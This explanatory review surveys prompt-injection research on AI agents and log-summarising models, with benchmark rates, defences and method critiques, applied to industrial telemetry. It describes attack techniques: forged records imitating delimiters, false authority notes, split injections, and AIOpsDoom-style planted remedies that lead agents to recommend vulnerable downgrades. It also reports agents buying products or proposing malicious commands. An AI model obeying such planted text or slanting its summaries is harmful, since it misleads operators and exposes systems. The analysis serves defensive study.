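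In InjecAgent, GPT-4 carried out the attacker's task in 24% of cases. The rate rose to 47% when the researchers put a fixed sentence before the instruction, telling the model to disregard everything else. The same sentence cut the success rate against Anthropic's Claude 2 from 11% to 3%, perhaps because it made the attack more obvious. Attacks succeeded about 7% of the time against a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to call tools, much less often than against the version above, which relied on a prompt to explain them. These figures leave out replies that the scoring program could not interpret.

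Zhan and colleagues then examined what made a case vulnerable. Success was more strongly associated with the user's task than with the attacker's task. For direct harm attacks, the strength of association (Cramér's V, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.28 for the user's task and 0.18 for the attacker's. Attacks also succeeded more often in fields that normally hold almost anything, such as the body of a social media post, than in fields with a narrower range of content, such as the name of a calendar event. These categories are rough because GPT-4 sorted the fields, by majority vote over three runs, but the difference was consistent across the agents tested.

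AgentDojo reports a success rate below 25% for attacks on the best-performing agents, but in its closer study of GPT-4o, the second most capable model tested, the main attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases. Results also varied greatly with the setting. The rate was 92% in the Slack workspace, possibly because the attacker there controlled much of what the tools returned. One travel task, which required both booking an expensive hotel and emailing out personal data, never succeeded.

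Both BIPIA and AgentDojo found that more capable models were easier to attack, partly because weak models often tried to do the attacker's task but failed. In the original AgentDojo tests, every model solved less than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack, so many attacks could have failed because the model wasn't able to carry them out.

### Where newer models stand

By 2026 the standard attacks had almost stopped working on at least one leading model. Choi and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, against 935 planted instructions from a later version of AgentDojo. With no added defence, about two of the attacks (0.2%) succeeded. OpenAI had trained the model to resist such instructions.

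This is a large improvement on GPT-4o, but AgentDojo and its attack texts had been public since 2024, so developers could have trained their models on similar examples. A low rate on a familiar test does not show how a model will respond to a different attack.

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models they had trained to resist injection. Pre-written attacks had success rates close to zero. The researchers then used programs that tried an attack, observed the agent's response and rewrote the text, often hundreds of times for one task. This raised the success rate on AgentDojo to between 0% and 10%, depending on the model. These are good results for a defence, though its designers ran the tests.

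In the same paper, an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned to resist attacks that an automated attacker had generated. But it still carried out the planted task in 47.5% of trials when it faced the strongest of three attacks it had not seen in training. Many of the training attacks had been rewordings of the same trick.

Planted text can also influence advice without making an agent do anything forbidden. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, a seller controls only the text about its own product and adds instructions for an assistant to favour it. The assistant runs on GPT-5, has information about the user's needs, and can explain why the product suits them. The researchers tested 144 combinations of task, user profile and difficulty in each of three simulated environments. Six language models, including GPT-5, took turns playing the user.

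In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, the share of simulated users who chose the seller's product rose in every combination of environment and user model, by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. The paper excluded products that clearly failed the user's main requirements, and the seller did not change any product facts. The result is relevant to a pump manufacturer that wants its own service contract recommended. Real operators might be harder to persuade than a language model, so the increases cannot be assumed to be the same size for them.

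### Planted text that passes as trusted data

Choi and colleagues describe an attack they call agent data injection, which is more relevant to telemetry than attacks that plant instructions. The attacker formats text in an untrusted field to look like a trusted part of the record, and the model continues the user's task using false data.

The attack imitates the delimiters between fields and records. In SQL injection, the attacker has to reproduce the delimiters exactly, because a conventional parser follows fixed rules and keeps an imperfect imitation inside its original field. A language model instead interprets the layout from patterns. In the experiments, models often accepted delimiters that a parser would have rejected, including ones that the tool had explicitly marked as ordinary text.

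At the pumping station, part of the technician's note could look like a later reading that shows normal pressure and the pump running. If the operator asked for the latest pressure, the model might report the attacker's figure, even though the pressure column held only genuine numbers.

Choi and colleagues first tested models without tools. They used 157 cases based on calendar events, emails, cloud files, comments and similar data. Most of the data came from real services, but the researchers wrote the paper reviews and web pages themselves. Some questions had a single value as the answer, such as who wrote the first comment, and others required the model to go through the whole response, such as counting the events. An attack succeeded if the model returned the attacker's data.

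The records were in JSON, a common text format that writes each field's name beside its value, and the web pages were lists of buttons and other elements with identifying numbers.

| Model | Success rate on JSON records | Success rate on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
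| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The dated model versions in this test are from August to December 2025, so newer models may do better or worse. The percentages for web pages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests a small set of attacks, so the differences between models in that column should be treated with some caution. The JSON results vary less between models. Without an attack, the models answered 81% to 85% of the JSON questions correctly, so they could read the format reasonably well.

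A complete false record worked much better than a few isolated false fields. In JSON, complete records succeeded in 31% to 43% of cases and isolated fields in 12% to 20%. An attacker therefore benefits from having enough space to imitate a whole record.

The researchers then tested a full agent. They adapted AgentDojo so that its tools returned JSON, and wrote 108 data injection attacks for its existing settings. Of these attacks, 49.1% succeeded against the GPT-5.2 agent with no added defence, although the same agent had followed only 0.2% of the planted instructions.

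The gap is large, but the two sets of attacks differed in more than the type of text. The 935 instructions came from a well-known benchmark, while the 108 data attacks were new ones written for the test. Some of the gap may disappear once developers also train models on false records. But the test shows that a model that resists planted instructions does not necessarily resist planted data.

Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on three web-browsing agents, Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. A product review imitated the entry for a button and reused the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When the agent tried to open more reviews, it bought the product instead. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gave page elements random identifiers that the attacker could not predict.

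One attack on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, used a stranger's comment on a software project. The comment contained text that looked like a second comment, written by the project's maintainer. The user had asked for the maintainer's fix, so the agent proposed running the stranger's command. Another attack included a fake record of the agent checking the code, and the agent then recommended accepting the malicious code. These products asked for permission before running a command, but the explanation they gave the user was based on the false record. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

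### Why the rates differ so much

The published rates run from zero to 100%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers set up their tests.

One large difference between experiments is whether the attack can change. An attack is static, as He and colleagues use the term, if someone writes the text in advance and uses it unchanged. In machine learning research, an adaptive attack is usually one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Security specialists also use "adaptive" for an attacker who tries repeatedly and learns from the results, which He and colleagues call "iterative-adaptive". The same model may have an attack success rate of 1% against a static attack and 10% against an iterative one.

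The number of attempts matters even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts would succeed is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, 100 independent attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent. Many experiments turn off the randomness in the model's replies, so repeating the same text in the same context should produce much the same result every time. Varying the wording helps the attacker more. AgentDojo compared four ways of presenting the planted task, and the success rate rose by about another 10% when an attack counted as successful if any of the four worked.

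Small details of the injected text can also have a large effect. The main attack in AgentDojo addressed the model and the user by name. It succeeded 47.7% of the time with the correct names, 45.8% with no names, and 23.2% with a wrong name for the user.

Results also vary with the scoring method, even on the same benchmark. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) used a language model to judge replies to BIPIA cases. It told the judge to count any influence from the planted text as a successful attack, even if the tested model had also done the user's task, and to lean towards success when unsure. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the simulated records have changed in the way the attacker wanted.

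InjecAgent and BIPIA both start with the hostile text already in the model's input, so they leave out the parts of a real product that might stop an attack. But a product can also add weaknesses. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat blocked certain prompts when a user typed them but not when they arrived in a web page.

Rankings of models have the same problem. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in AgentDojo's four settings, using two attack surfaces (routes by which hostile text can reach the agent), to see whether comparisons between models hold when the test conditions change. A utility choosing a model for alarm summaries should be wary of a ranking based on tests with emails and bank payments.

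### What carries over to telemetry

Injection through telemetry works by the same basic mechanism as injection through documents, because a model receives a log entry and an email as the same kind of tokens. However, the published success rates do not carry over to telemetry, which differs from documents in ways that sometimes help the attacker and sometimes the defender.

Telemetry records are usually short. An email or web page has room for a long explanation, a false record and an appeal to urgency, while the pumping station's device name has room for only 64 characters. Debenedetti and colleagues list limits on the length and format of planted text as a future improvement to their benchmark, so its original attack success rates were measured with fewer restrictions on the attacker than many telemetry fields would impose. InjecAgent's result for narrow fields also suggests that such restrictions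 hinder attacks, but those tests still put a complete instruction into the field, and a real device name field might cut it off halfway.

An attacker who can alter only a number cannot use any of the attacks in these benchmarks, and an outsider's user name may not reach the log intact. The technician's note most resembles the documents in the experiments, so the results are most informative for attacks through such notes.

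Telemetry's fixed fields allow stricter checks than are possible on a web page, but they also make records easy to imitate once an attacker knows the format. The tests on JSON suggest that models can mistake such imitations for genuine records. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the format, since anyone can run a copy of a commercial product or read the code of an open-source one. A utility that has written its own serialiser may be harder to attack, unless an insider leaks an example of its output.

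Operators often want totals and trends, such as the number of low-pressure alarms since midnight. An attacker could change these answers by adding a false record, without replacing a genuine one. In the agent tests, one kind of attack added a false item to a list, such as an extra bank transaction, and the agent included it in the total. A false alarm record inside a technician's note could distort a count in the same way.

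An attack might be weaker when one hostile entry sits among hundreds of normal ones, because it is a small part of the context. Greshake and colleagues' difficulty with larger programs and the high success rate in AgentDojo's Slack setting both fit this idea, although neither test isolated the effect. An attacker can sometimes raise the hostile share by sending more entries. One failed login in a batch of 200 log entries is 0.5% of the batch. If the attacker causes 600 failed logins and the other 199 entries stay the same, the share rises to 75%. That many failed logins would probably set off an alarm, but the alarm might lead someone to ask the model for a summary.

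Planted text worked best near the end of the material in BIPIA and near the end of a tool result in AgentDojo, where the average success rate reached 70%. Logs are normally chronological. If the serialiser puts the newest entry last, an attacker who can trigger an entry just before the operator asks a question can place text near the end.

Attackers who inject text through telemetry usually get less feedback than the automated attackers in *PIPETTE*. The outsider at the login page sees only that the login failed, not the operator's summary. This makes it hard to improve the injected text by trial and error on the real system. An attacker could practise on a copy of the product, but the copy would lack the plant's own records and prompts.

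An advisory system also needs a different measure of attack success. AgentDojo can check whether an email was sent, but a misleading summary changes nothing until the operator acts, so a benchmark that checks only the model's actions could miss the harm. In one InjecAgent case, a note about a budget contained an instruction to give a stranger access to a smart lock. The model did not follow the instruction, but quoted it to the user as the content of the note. Zhan and colleagues counted this as a failed attack, which was reasonable for an agent that controls locks. If the note had instead contained a false diagnosis of a pump, quoting it to the operator might have been enough for the attack to succeed.

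Telemetry accumulates over months, but most benchmark trials end after a single task. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. Chu classified the papers alone, so another reader might have sorted a few differently. The lack of such a benchmark matters for any decision-support system that saves its own incident summaries. A false note from a pump repair in March could enter a summary and reappear in June as part of the pump's history, when nobody may remember that it came from a contractor's laptop.

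## Experiments on models that summarise and classify logs

In a few experiments, the model only reads security logs and tells a person what they contain. These experiments are closer to decision support than most benchmarks built on emails and web pages, which score what an agent does with its tools.

The most detailed of these experiments is *Poisoning the Watchtower*, a May 2026 preprint by Rohan Pandey and Archit Bhujang. It compares several attacks, tasks and defences on the same sort of data, so readers can see which combinations are dangerous. It tests only one model, which is old.

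### The logs, the attacks and the defences

Pandey and Bhujang wrote a program that generated 200 log entries for each task. Of these, 120 recorded an attack, such as SQL injection or a run of logins with stolen passwords, and 80 recorded harmless activity. The program took its field names and attack scenarios from two public datasets for intrusion detection research, but built the entries from templates. It then added hostile text to one randomly chosen field in each malicious entry, such as the web address or the attempted user name, and left the evidence of the attack in place.

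The researchers used four kinds of hostile text. A plain override is an order to the model to disregard its instructions and call the entry harmless. A false claim of authority is a similar order written as a note from someone in charge of security. Imitated structure is text that makes the entry seem to end early, followed by a finished verdict. Fake encoding is an override with a prefix that makes it look like encoded data. The words after the prefix are still readable, so the results for fake encoding are weak evidence about attacks that do hide their words. At the pumping station, an outsider could type any of the four into the user name box of the remote login page, although a length limit might cut off the longer ones.

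The model was gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024. It had no tools and analysed one entry at a time. Depending on the task, it labelled the entry, summarised the incident or recommended a response.

Each task ran under four arrangements. In the undefended one, the program pasted the fields into the user's message, and the system prompt only gave the model a role. Structured prompting put tags around each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted data. Sanitising kept both and added a keyword filter that removed phrases typical of prompt injection. Constrained output kept the tags and the warning but not the filter, and forced the reply into a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations. With four kinds of text, four arrangements and three tasks, there were 48 conditions in total.

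### What each attack achieved

An attack on labels succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. An attack on recommendations succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged staff from escalating the incident. For summaries, the researchers used a broader rule and counted any that accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or called the activity harmless when the entry showed otherwise.

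The table gives the success rate without defences, followed by the rate with constrained output.

| Hostile text | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain override | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False claim of authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitated structure | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Fake encoding | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Plain overrides never caused a model to label a malicious entry benign, with or without a defence. Pandey and Bhujang think this is because the wording is a well-known target of safety training. A security team that tested its own assistant with only this attack would get a falsely reassuring result.

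False claims of authority caused the undefended model to miss 68% of malicious entries, or about 82 of the 120. The planted text falsely stated that someone had already approved the entry and ordered the model to mark it harmless. The experiment did not test these two parts separately, so either could have caused the misses. This matters when choosing a defence, because a model trained to ignore orders in data might still rely on the false fact.

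Structured prompting cut the rate for false authority to 15%, sanitising to 22% and constrained output to 33%. Constrained output did worse than structured prompting even though it includes structured prompting. The researchers suggest that a model limited to a binary choice gives more weight to the forged authority, but their description of the method lists three labels. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 15% and 33% in samples of 120, so the fixed reply format seems to have helped the attacker, for reasons that are still unclear.

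### How a summary fails without a false label

Without defences, hostile text that used imitated structure distorted 96% of summaries but only 17% of labels. The model, the entries and the kind of hostile text were the same in both cases, so the difference in task must account for most of the gap.

Labelling an entry requires one decision, while summarising it also requires the model to choose which details to include and how certain to sound. Hostile text can influence any of these choices. Suppose the log at the pumping station records 40 failed logins followed by a successful one from an unfamiliar address. A summary that mentions "routine login activity, including one maintenance session" contains no label and perhaps no plainly false sentence, but an operator who read it would not know that someone had broken in.

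The scoring rules explain part of the gap between summaries and labels. An attack on a summary counted as successful if the model softened its description, but an attack on a label did not count if the model only downgraded a malicious entry to "suspicious". Pandey and Bhujang report that such downgrades stayed below 8% in every labelling condition. Counting them would raise the success rate for labels from 17% to less than 25%, still far below the 96% for summaries.

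Averaged over the four kinds of text, the attack success rate was 38% for undefended summaries and 21% for each of the other two tasks when undefended. However, false claims of authority worked better on undefended labels (68%) than on undefended summaries (49%).

The researchers also counted how often a summary explicitly called the entry benign. That rate was zero for imitated structure, even where the attack distorted 96% of summaries. They conclude that a monitoring program looking for explicit "benign" labels would miss nearly all successful attacks on summaries.

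In the paper's own example, the model described an entry containing obvious SQL injection as routine traffic and added that it had been "classified as benign". One such summary among 120 should have appeared in the results as 1%, but the paper reports a rate of zero under every arrangement. The scoring program may have missed the phrase, in which case a monitor that searched for the word "benign" would do somewhat better than the paper implies. The paper also doesn't report how many of the summaries in the 96% left out the attack, how many softened it and how many declared it harmless.

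Omissions need a different check from false statements. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the fields that support any verdict of "harmless". The citations would help an analyst test that verdict, but an event missing from the summary has no citation. A conventional program could instead compare the summary with the alarms from ordinary detection rules. If the rules flagged 12 events and the summary mentions 9, the program can list the other 3 for the analyst without interpreting any of the text.

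### What the defences changed

Across all attacks and tasks, the mean success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 17.3% with structured prompting, 13.2% with sanitising and 11.8% with constrained output. These averages include plain overrides and fake encoding, which an informed attacker would avoid because they rarely worked even without a defence. Readers can calculate the means for the other two attacks from the published results.

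| Arrangement | All four attacks | False authority and imitated structure only |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 26.6% | 50.5% |
| Structured prompting | 17.3% | 33.2% |
| Sanitising | 13.2% | 22.5% |
| Constrained output | 11.8% | 23.5% |

Constrained output was no better than sanitising against the attacks that work. The paper calls it the strongest defence, but its lead comes entirely from its results against plain overrides. Sanitising is applied before the model reads the entry and constrained output after, so combining them might help, but the study did not test this.

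Plain overrides distorted 7% of summaries without defences and 15% with the filter, so sanitising seems to have made distortion more common. The difference is about ten summaries and may be chance. But a filter that deletes words from a log can also delete evidence, and the model may then describe the entry less fully.

No attacker in the experiment adapted to the defence. Someone who knew about the keyword filter could reword the same false claim, so the attack success rates measured with sanitising are probably lower than a determined attacker would achieve.

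A more drastic defence is to keep all outsiders' text away from the model. In *Agent-Native Telemetry*, He and Yu (2026) propose a format in which programs report changes of state as typed records, such as a service going from ready to degraded. Free text stays in a separate store, and the record holds only a reference to it. None of their 50 injection trials per configuration succeeded, although the 95% confidence interval includes true success rates of up to 7%. The format suits running servers better than investigating break-ins, because an analyst often needs to see exactly what the attacker typed, and a model that opens the separate store to find out is again exposed to the hostile text.

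### Missing baselines

Each condition in *Poisoning the Watchtower* included 80 harmless entries to expose any defence that labelled everything malicious. The paper does not report how the model classified them, which is a serious gap.

One study suggests that gpt-4o-mini often mistakes false alarms for real attacks. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested whether models could tell the two apart in alerts from two datasets, with no planted text. One of the datasets, CIC-IDS2017, also supplied field names for Pandey and Bhujang's logs. gpt-4o-mini classified 18 of 50 false alarms as real attacks on one dataset and 16 of 30 on the other, while GPT-5 misclassified none of the same 80. This tendency might have protected gpt-4o-mini from some of the attacks on its labels.

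Pandey and Bhujang also give no results for malicious entries without hostile text, so some of the attacks they count as successful could be ordinary mistakes by the model. The failed attacks provide a rough baseline. In the tests with fake encoding, the model mislabelled no malicious entries and mentioned the attack in every summary. Ordinary mistakes therefore can't explain a rate of 96%, unless the fake encoding made the model more likely to detect attacks. They could still explain some of the lower rates.

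In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) asked an open model with 14 billion parameters whether a log entry contained an attack on the model itself. It recognised 50 of 200 such entries (25.0%) and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless lines from real systems. With a guardrail, a separate check that screens each entry before the main model receives it, the system caught 189 of the 200 (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one harmless line.

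A false alarm rate of 0.1% means about 10 wrongly blocked lines for every 10,000 harmless ones, which a security team could probably tolerate. The delay is harder to accept, because the median time per entry rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on the researchers' machine. At that rate, 1,000 entries processed one after another would take about four hours instead of five minutes.

The high detection rate may not apply to the attacks that worked best against gpt-4o-mini. Koutidis and colleagues took their hostile text from public collections of requests for harmful content and wrapped it in log formats. Such requests look much more out of place in a log than a note claiming that the security manager has approved an entry.

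### Synthetic logs and automatic scoring

Templates make an experiment easy to run and repeat, but they make its entries resemble one another. Pandey and Bhujang's confidence intervals, about 7 to 9 percentage points either way, assume 120 independent cases. If many entries are variations on a few templates, with a few versions of the hostile text, the real uncertainty is greater. Results of 22% and 16% might then not be distinguishable, though 96% and 38% still would be.

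Real logs also contain shortened fields, values rewritten by collection software and details specific to one manufacturer's products. The researchers acknowledge that these could help or hinder an attack. Seymour, who tested injection through a production system, lists two possible effects that the synthetic study did not measure. An attacker could send analysts after a decoy or prevent the model from reaching any conclusion.

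Automatic scoring is a greater concern for summaries than for labels, because a program can easily recognise a label, but deciding whether a paragraph "omits" or "softens" an attack takes judgement. The paper describes no human check of these scores. Two analysts might well disagree about a summary that mentions "unusual database characters" without naming SQL injection. If the scoring program counted every such summary as a successful attack, the 96% success rate would overstate the danger to a competent reader. Human scoring of even 100 summaries would show how large the problem is.

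### Why the simulator failed

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator that imitates the model's results without calling the model, so others can test the code for free and get identical results each time. The researchers set it to match findings from earlier papers on prompt injection, then compared its predictions with gpt-4o-mini's results in all 48 conditions.

The predictions were poor. Their average error was 30 percentage points for labels, 27 for summaries and 22 for recommendations. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations. For labels, this means that the predictions accounted for only about 5% of the variation between conditions.

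The simulator's largest error was predicting that plain overrides would hide 92% of malicious entries from an undefended model, when in fact they hid none. It used success rates from earlier papers, in which these attacks had been strong, but developers had since trained their models against them.

It predicted the effect of imitated structure on undefended summaries almost exactly (95% predicted, 96% actual) but underestimated how often the attack would get past the defences. Earlier papers had not measured this combination of attack, task and defence, so there was little data to calibrate it on.

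The failure is also a reason to be cautious about the main results, because a rate measured on gpt-4o-mini could mislead someone choosing a newer model, just as the earlier papers misled the simulator.

### Other tests on logs

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three commercial-grade models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 were hostile. The attacks aimed to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the output. Without defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. The abstract does not name the models, so readers cannot tell from it whether they were new.

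The two studies counted different outcomes, so the average of 83.4% can't be compared directly with the mean of 26.6% without defences in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. The lower mean is also partly due to half of that study's attacks, which hardly ever worked. The mean for the other half was 50.5%. Neither 83.4% nor 26.6% can serve as the general rate for log summaries.

Karanjai and colleagues added an attack that splits the hostile text across several log entries. A filter that checks one entry at a time receives only harmless-looking pieces, while the model receives them together. The attack succeeded 76.4% of the time. Pandey and Bhujang could not have found it, because their model received only one entry at a time.

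Karanjai and colleagues report that combining an input filter, a stricter prompt and an output check reduced the attack success rate by 90.4%, to 8.4%. However, an attacker who can cause hundreds of log entries may need only one success. The researchers recommend that people continue to oversee important security decisions.

Neither study shows what happens when one hostile entry sits among many ordinary ones. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, an unsigned report that has not been peer reviewed, tested this. It used five small open models from 2023 and 2024, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A retrieval program searched the logs for entries relevant to the analyst's question and passed them to the model, which wrote a summary. The planted text was meant to make the model include in its summary an instruction for the analyst to contact the attacker. Each cell in the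 table covers 250 runs.

| Logs available | One planted entry | Several planted entries | One planted entry worded like a security event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

In two of the four cases with a zero success rate, the retrieval program never selected the planted entry. One case had a single ordinary planted entry among 100 logs, and the other had the entry worded like a security event among 50. In the remaining two cases, the model received the planted text every time but did not follow it. A developer who saw only the success rate would wrongly conclude that the model had resisted the attack in all four cases.

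The results support the idea that ordinary entries dilute an attack, but not strongly enough to rely on it. The report describes retrieval as working either every time or never, which suggests that each condition used one fixed set of logs. If so, 250 runs amount to a single test of retrieval. Analysts also narrow their searches, which can filter out ordinary entries. An operator at the pumping station who asks only about failed logins since midnight might give the model ten entries, several of them written by the attacker.

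Repeating the planted entry did not reliably help the attacker. With 10 logs, repetition cut the success rate from 60.4% to 13.6%, perhaps because it made the text look like noise. With 50 logs, it raised the rate from zero to 14.0%. Emerging Evaluations Project counted only summaries that followed the planted text, so a summary that merely left out a real attack would not have counted as a success.

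All these studies found that text in a log can change what a model writes about it, and both of the studies that tried several defences on summaries found that some attacks still succeeded. Success rates varied widely between the studies. The highest were 96% in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, when the model received one entry at a time, and 100% in *The blind sentinel*, when Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the small models, received 10 logs. Both tests gave the model few or no other entries, which fits the dilution result.

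### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the 48 conditions on a named 2026 model, but tests of agents that propose and run repairs give some indication of how newer models might behave. *LogJack* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a command planted in cloud logs, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. However, those tests measured whether an agent ran a command word for word, and a model that refuses to do so can still write a misleading summary.

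In tests by Choi and colleagues on emails and similar data, GPT-5.2 followed almost none of the planted instructions but accepted about half of the false records. GPT-4o-mini also ignored plain overrides but was misled by imitated structure. If the pattern holds for logs, newer models will resist planted instructions better than they resist text that looks like a genuine part of the log.

The experiment would be easy to repeat because the researchers designed their code for reuse and the full set of conditions needs only 9,600 short replies from a model. A useful repeat would add malicious entries with no hostile text, report the errors on harmless entries, and have analysts read a sample of the summaries.

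## Experiments on agents that diagnose faults and recommend repairs

An agent that investigates a fault chooses which logs, metrics and traces to read, whereas a model that labels log entries one at a time reads only what the surrounding program gives it. The agent then recommends a repair, so an attacker who misleads it can get it to recommend a harmful change as the repair.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested prompt injection through telemetry on working web applications. "AIOps" is short for AI for IT operations. In an interview for The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 11.1.25* (2025), Pasquini dated the term to 2016, when it mainly meant machine-learning models that detect anomalies. It now mostly refers to language models that support or replace human operators.

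The researchers released a preprint in August 2025 with 120 trials on two applications. The final paper, for USENIX Security 2026, reports 180 trials on three applications. The success rates for the original two are the same in both versions, so the researchers seem to have kept the original trials and added 60.

### From alert to recommendation

Root cause analysis is the search for the fault behind a visible problem. At the pumping station, low pressure is the visible problem and the burst main is the root cause. An operator who settles on the wrong cause will usually choose the wrong repair, such as raising the pump speed.

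Pasquini and colleagues divide the agent's work into three steps. The agent starts at a scheduled time or when it receives an alert or a user's complaint. It then gathers data over several rounds, running one query or command in each and using the result to choose the next. Once it reaches a confident diagnosis, it submits a root cause and a remedy. An engineer may review these and carry out the repair, or a second agent may do so automatically.

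In one run, a website was returning many errors. The agent listed the available metrics and checked network errors, dropped packets and memory use. On the fifth step it opened the web server's logs, which contained the planted text.

### How an outsider supplies the diagnosis

The attacker in the experiment has no password and does not know which model or agent the company uses. The attack needs only a public website and at least one kind of telemetry that records something visitors send.

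The attacker examines the site from outside and picks a harmful change that could pass for a repair, such as downgrading software to a version with a known security hole. The attacker then writes a short text that gives a false cause for errors on the site and offers this change as the remedy.

Next, the attacker sends requests that are bound to fail, with the text in a field such as the requested address or the attempted user name. Developers usually log the input that caused an error to help engineers diagnose it, so the text enters the log. The researchers automated this stage with a program called AIOpsDoom, which lists the inputs a site accepts and tries the text in each. In one example, 120 requests left 29 records containing the text.

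A burst of failed requests can also set off an alert. The agent then investigates a symptom the attacker created and finds the attacker's written explanation of it. If anyone carries out the remedy, the attacker can exploit the weakness it creates.

Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking means meeting an objective through a shortcut the system's designers did not intend, and here the attacker supplies the shortcut. The planted text is a misleading explanation, like the false note at the pumping station, but it also presents the remedy as advice to act on, and AIOpsDoom adds a short label calling the text a hint or solution. The researchers found that these labels helped the attack, especially against more capable models, but they published no figures on the labels' effect, so it is unclear how well the explanation would have worked alone.

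### The 180 trials

The researchers used AIOpsLab, a benchmark that runs complete web applications and gives agents the tools to investigate them. The applications were SocialNet, a social network made up of more than twenty services; AstronomyShop, an online shop; and HotelReservation, which takes hotel bookings. The researchers tested two agents, ReAct and Flash. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Flash also supervises its own workflow and draws on past failures. Both could read logs, metrics and traces and run commands, and both had to submit an answer within 35 rounds. Each agent ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1.

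The attacker wanted the agent to recommend one of three remedies. The first added a software source that the attacker controlled, which would let the attacker install any program. Another replaced a service with an older, vulnerable version. The last switched the application's health checks from encrypted to unencrypted connections. The researchers tried every combination five times:

3 applications × 2 agents × 2 models × 3 remedies × 5 repeats = 180 trials

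An alert went off when an application returned more than 100 errors in 60 seconds. The applications had no real fault, so the correct diagnosis was that someone was sending bad requests. The main trials therefore did not test how agents respond to planted text during a real outage. Other evidence would then point to the real cause and might outweigh the planted text. However, if the fault were hard to diagnose, an agent might be more likely to accept the answer that the text supplied.

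An attack counted as successful if the agent's submitted remedy matched the attacker's, as judged by a separate model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes, but a sample this small is compatible with an error rate of up to 17%.

The success rate does not distinguish firm recommendations from hedged ones. One manipulated diagnosis in the preprint suggested either switching the health checks to unencrypted connections or fixing the server's encryption. An engineer could have chosen the second option and avoided the harm.

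### Success rates and the missing failures

The attack succeeded in 90% of trials. The counts in the table follow from the percentages that Pasquini and colleagues report for each part of the design.

| Part of the design | Setting | Success rate | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet | 97% | 58 of 60 |
| | AstronomyShop | 92% | 55 of 60 |
| | HotelReservation | 82% | 49 of 60 |
| Agent | ReAct | 91% | 82 of 90 |
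| | Flash | 89% | 80 of 90 |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% | 86 of 90 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% | 76 of 90 |
| Remedy | New software source | 88% | 53 of 60 |
| | Weaker configuration | 88% | 53 of 60 |
| | Older version | 93% | 56 of 60 |

The two agents differ by only two successful trials, so we can conclude very little from comparing them. The researchers suggest that the older version worked best as a remedy because it most resembled a normal repair. That is plausible, but the older version had only three more successes, which could be due to chance.

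The paper's counts of failed trials are slightly inconsistent. Its success rates imply 2 failures on SocialNet, 5 on AstronomyShop and 11 on HotelReservation, or 18 in total, but its breakdown of why attacks failed covers 13 failures on HotelReservation, for a total of 20. The preprint's results for every combination on HotelReservation also add up to 11 failures, and the paper doesn't explain the other two. Counting them would lower the success rate on HotelReservation from 82% to 78% and the overall rate from 90% to 89%, which makes little difference to the paper's conclusions.

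The breakdown is still useful because it separates attacks the agent resisted from attacks it never encountered. The planted text did not reach the agent in 9 of the 20 failed attacks. In 7, the agent read the text but ignored it or was only weakly influenced by it, and in the other 4 it recognised an attack. When the text did reach the agent, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time.

On AstronomyShop, 4 of the 5 attack failures happened because the injected text never reached the agent. The shop produces so much telemetry that outsiders cannot influence that the agent could finish its investigation without opening a record containing the text. The same kind of dilution protected the agent in *The blind sentinel*, and it is equally unreliable here, because an agent that happened to open a log containing the text would lose the protection.

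### Damaged text

HotelReservation was the hardest application to attack because outsiders' text appeared only in its traces, and the traces recorded nothing about each request except its web address. Web addresses cannot contain spaces or certain punctuation marks, so software replaces these with codes that begin with a percent sign. The agent therefore read the attacker's sentence as a long string of words and codes. In 6 of the 13 recorded failures, the agent read this string but ignored it or gave it little weight.

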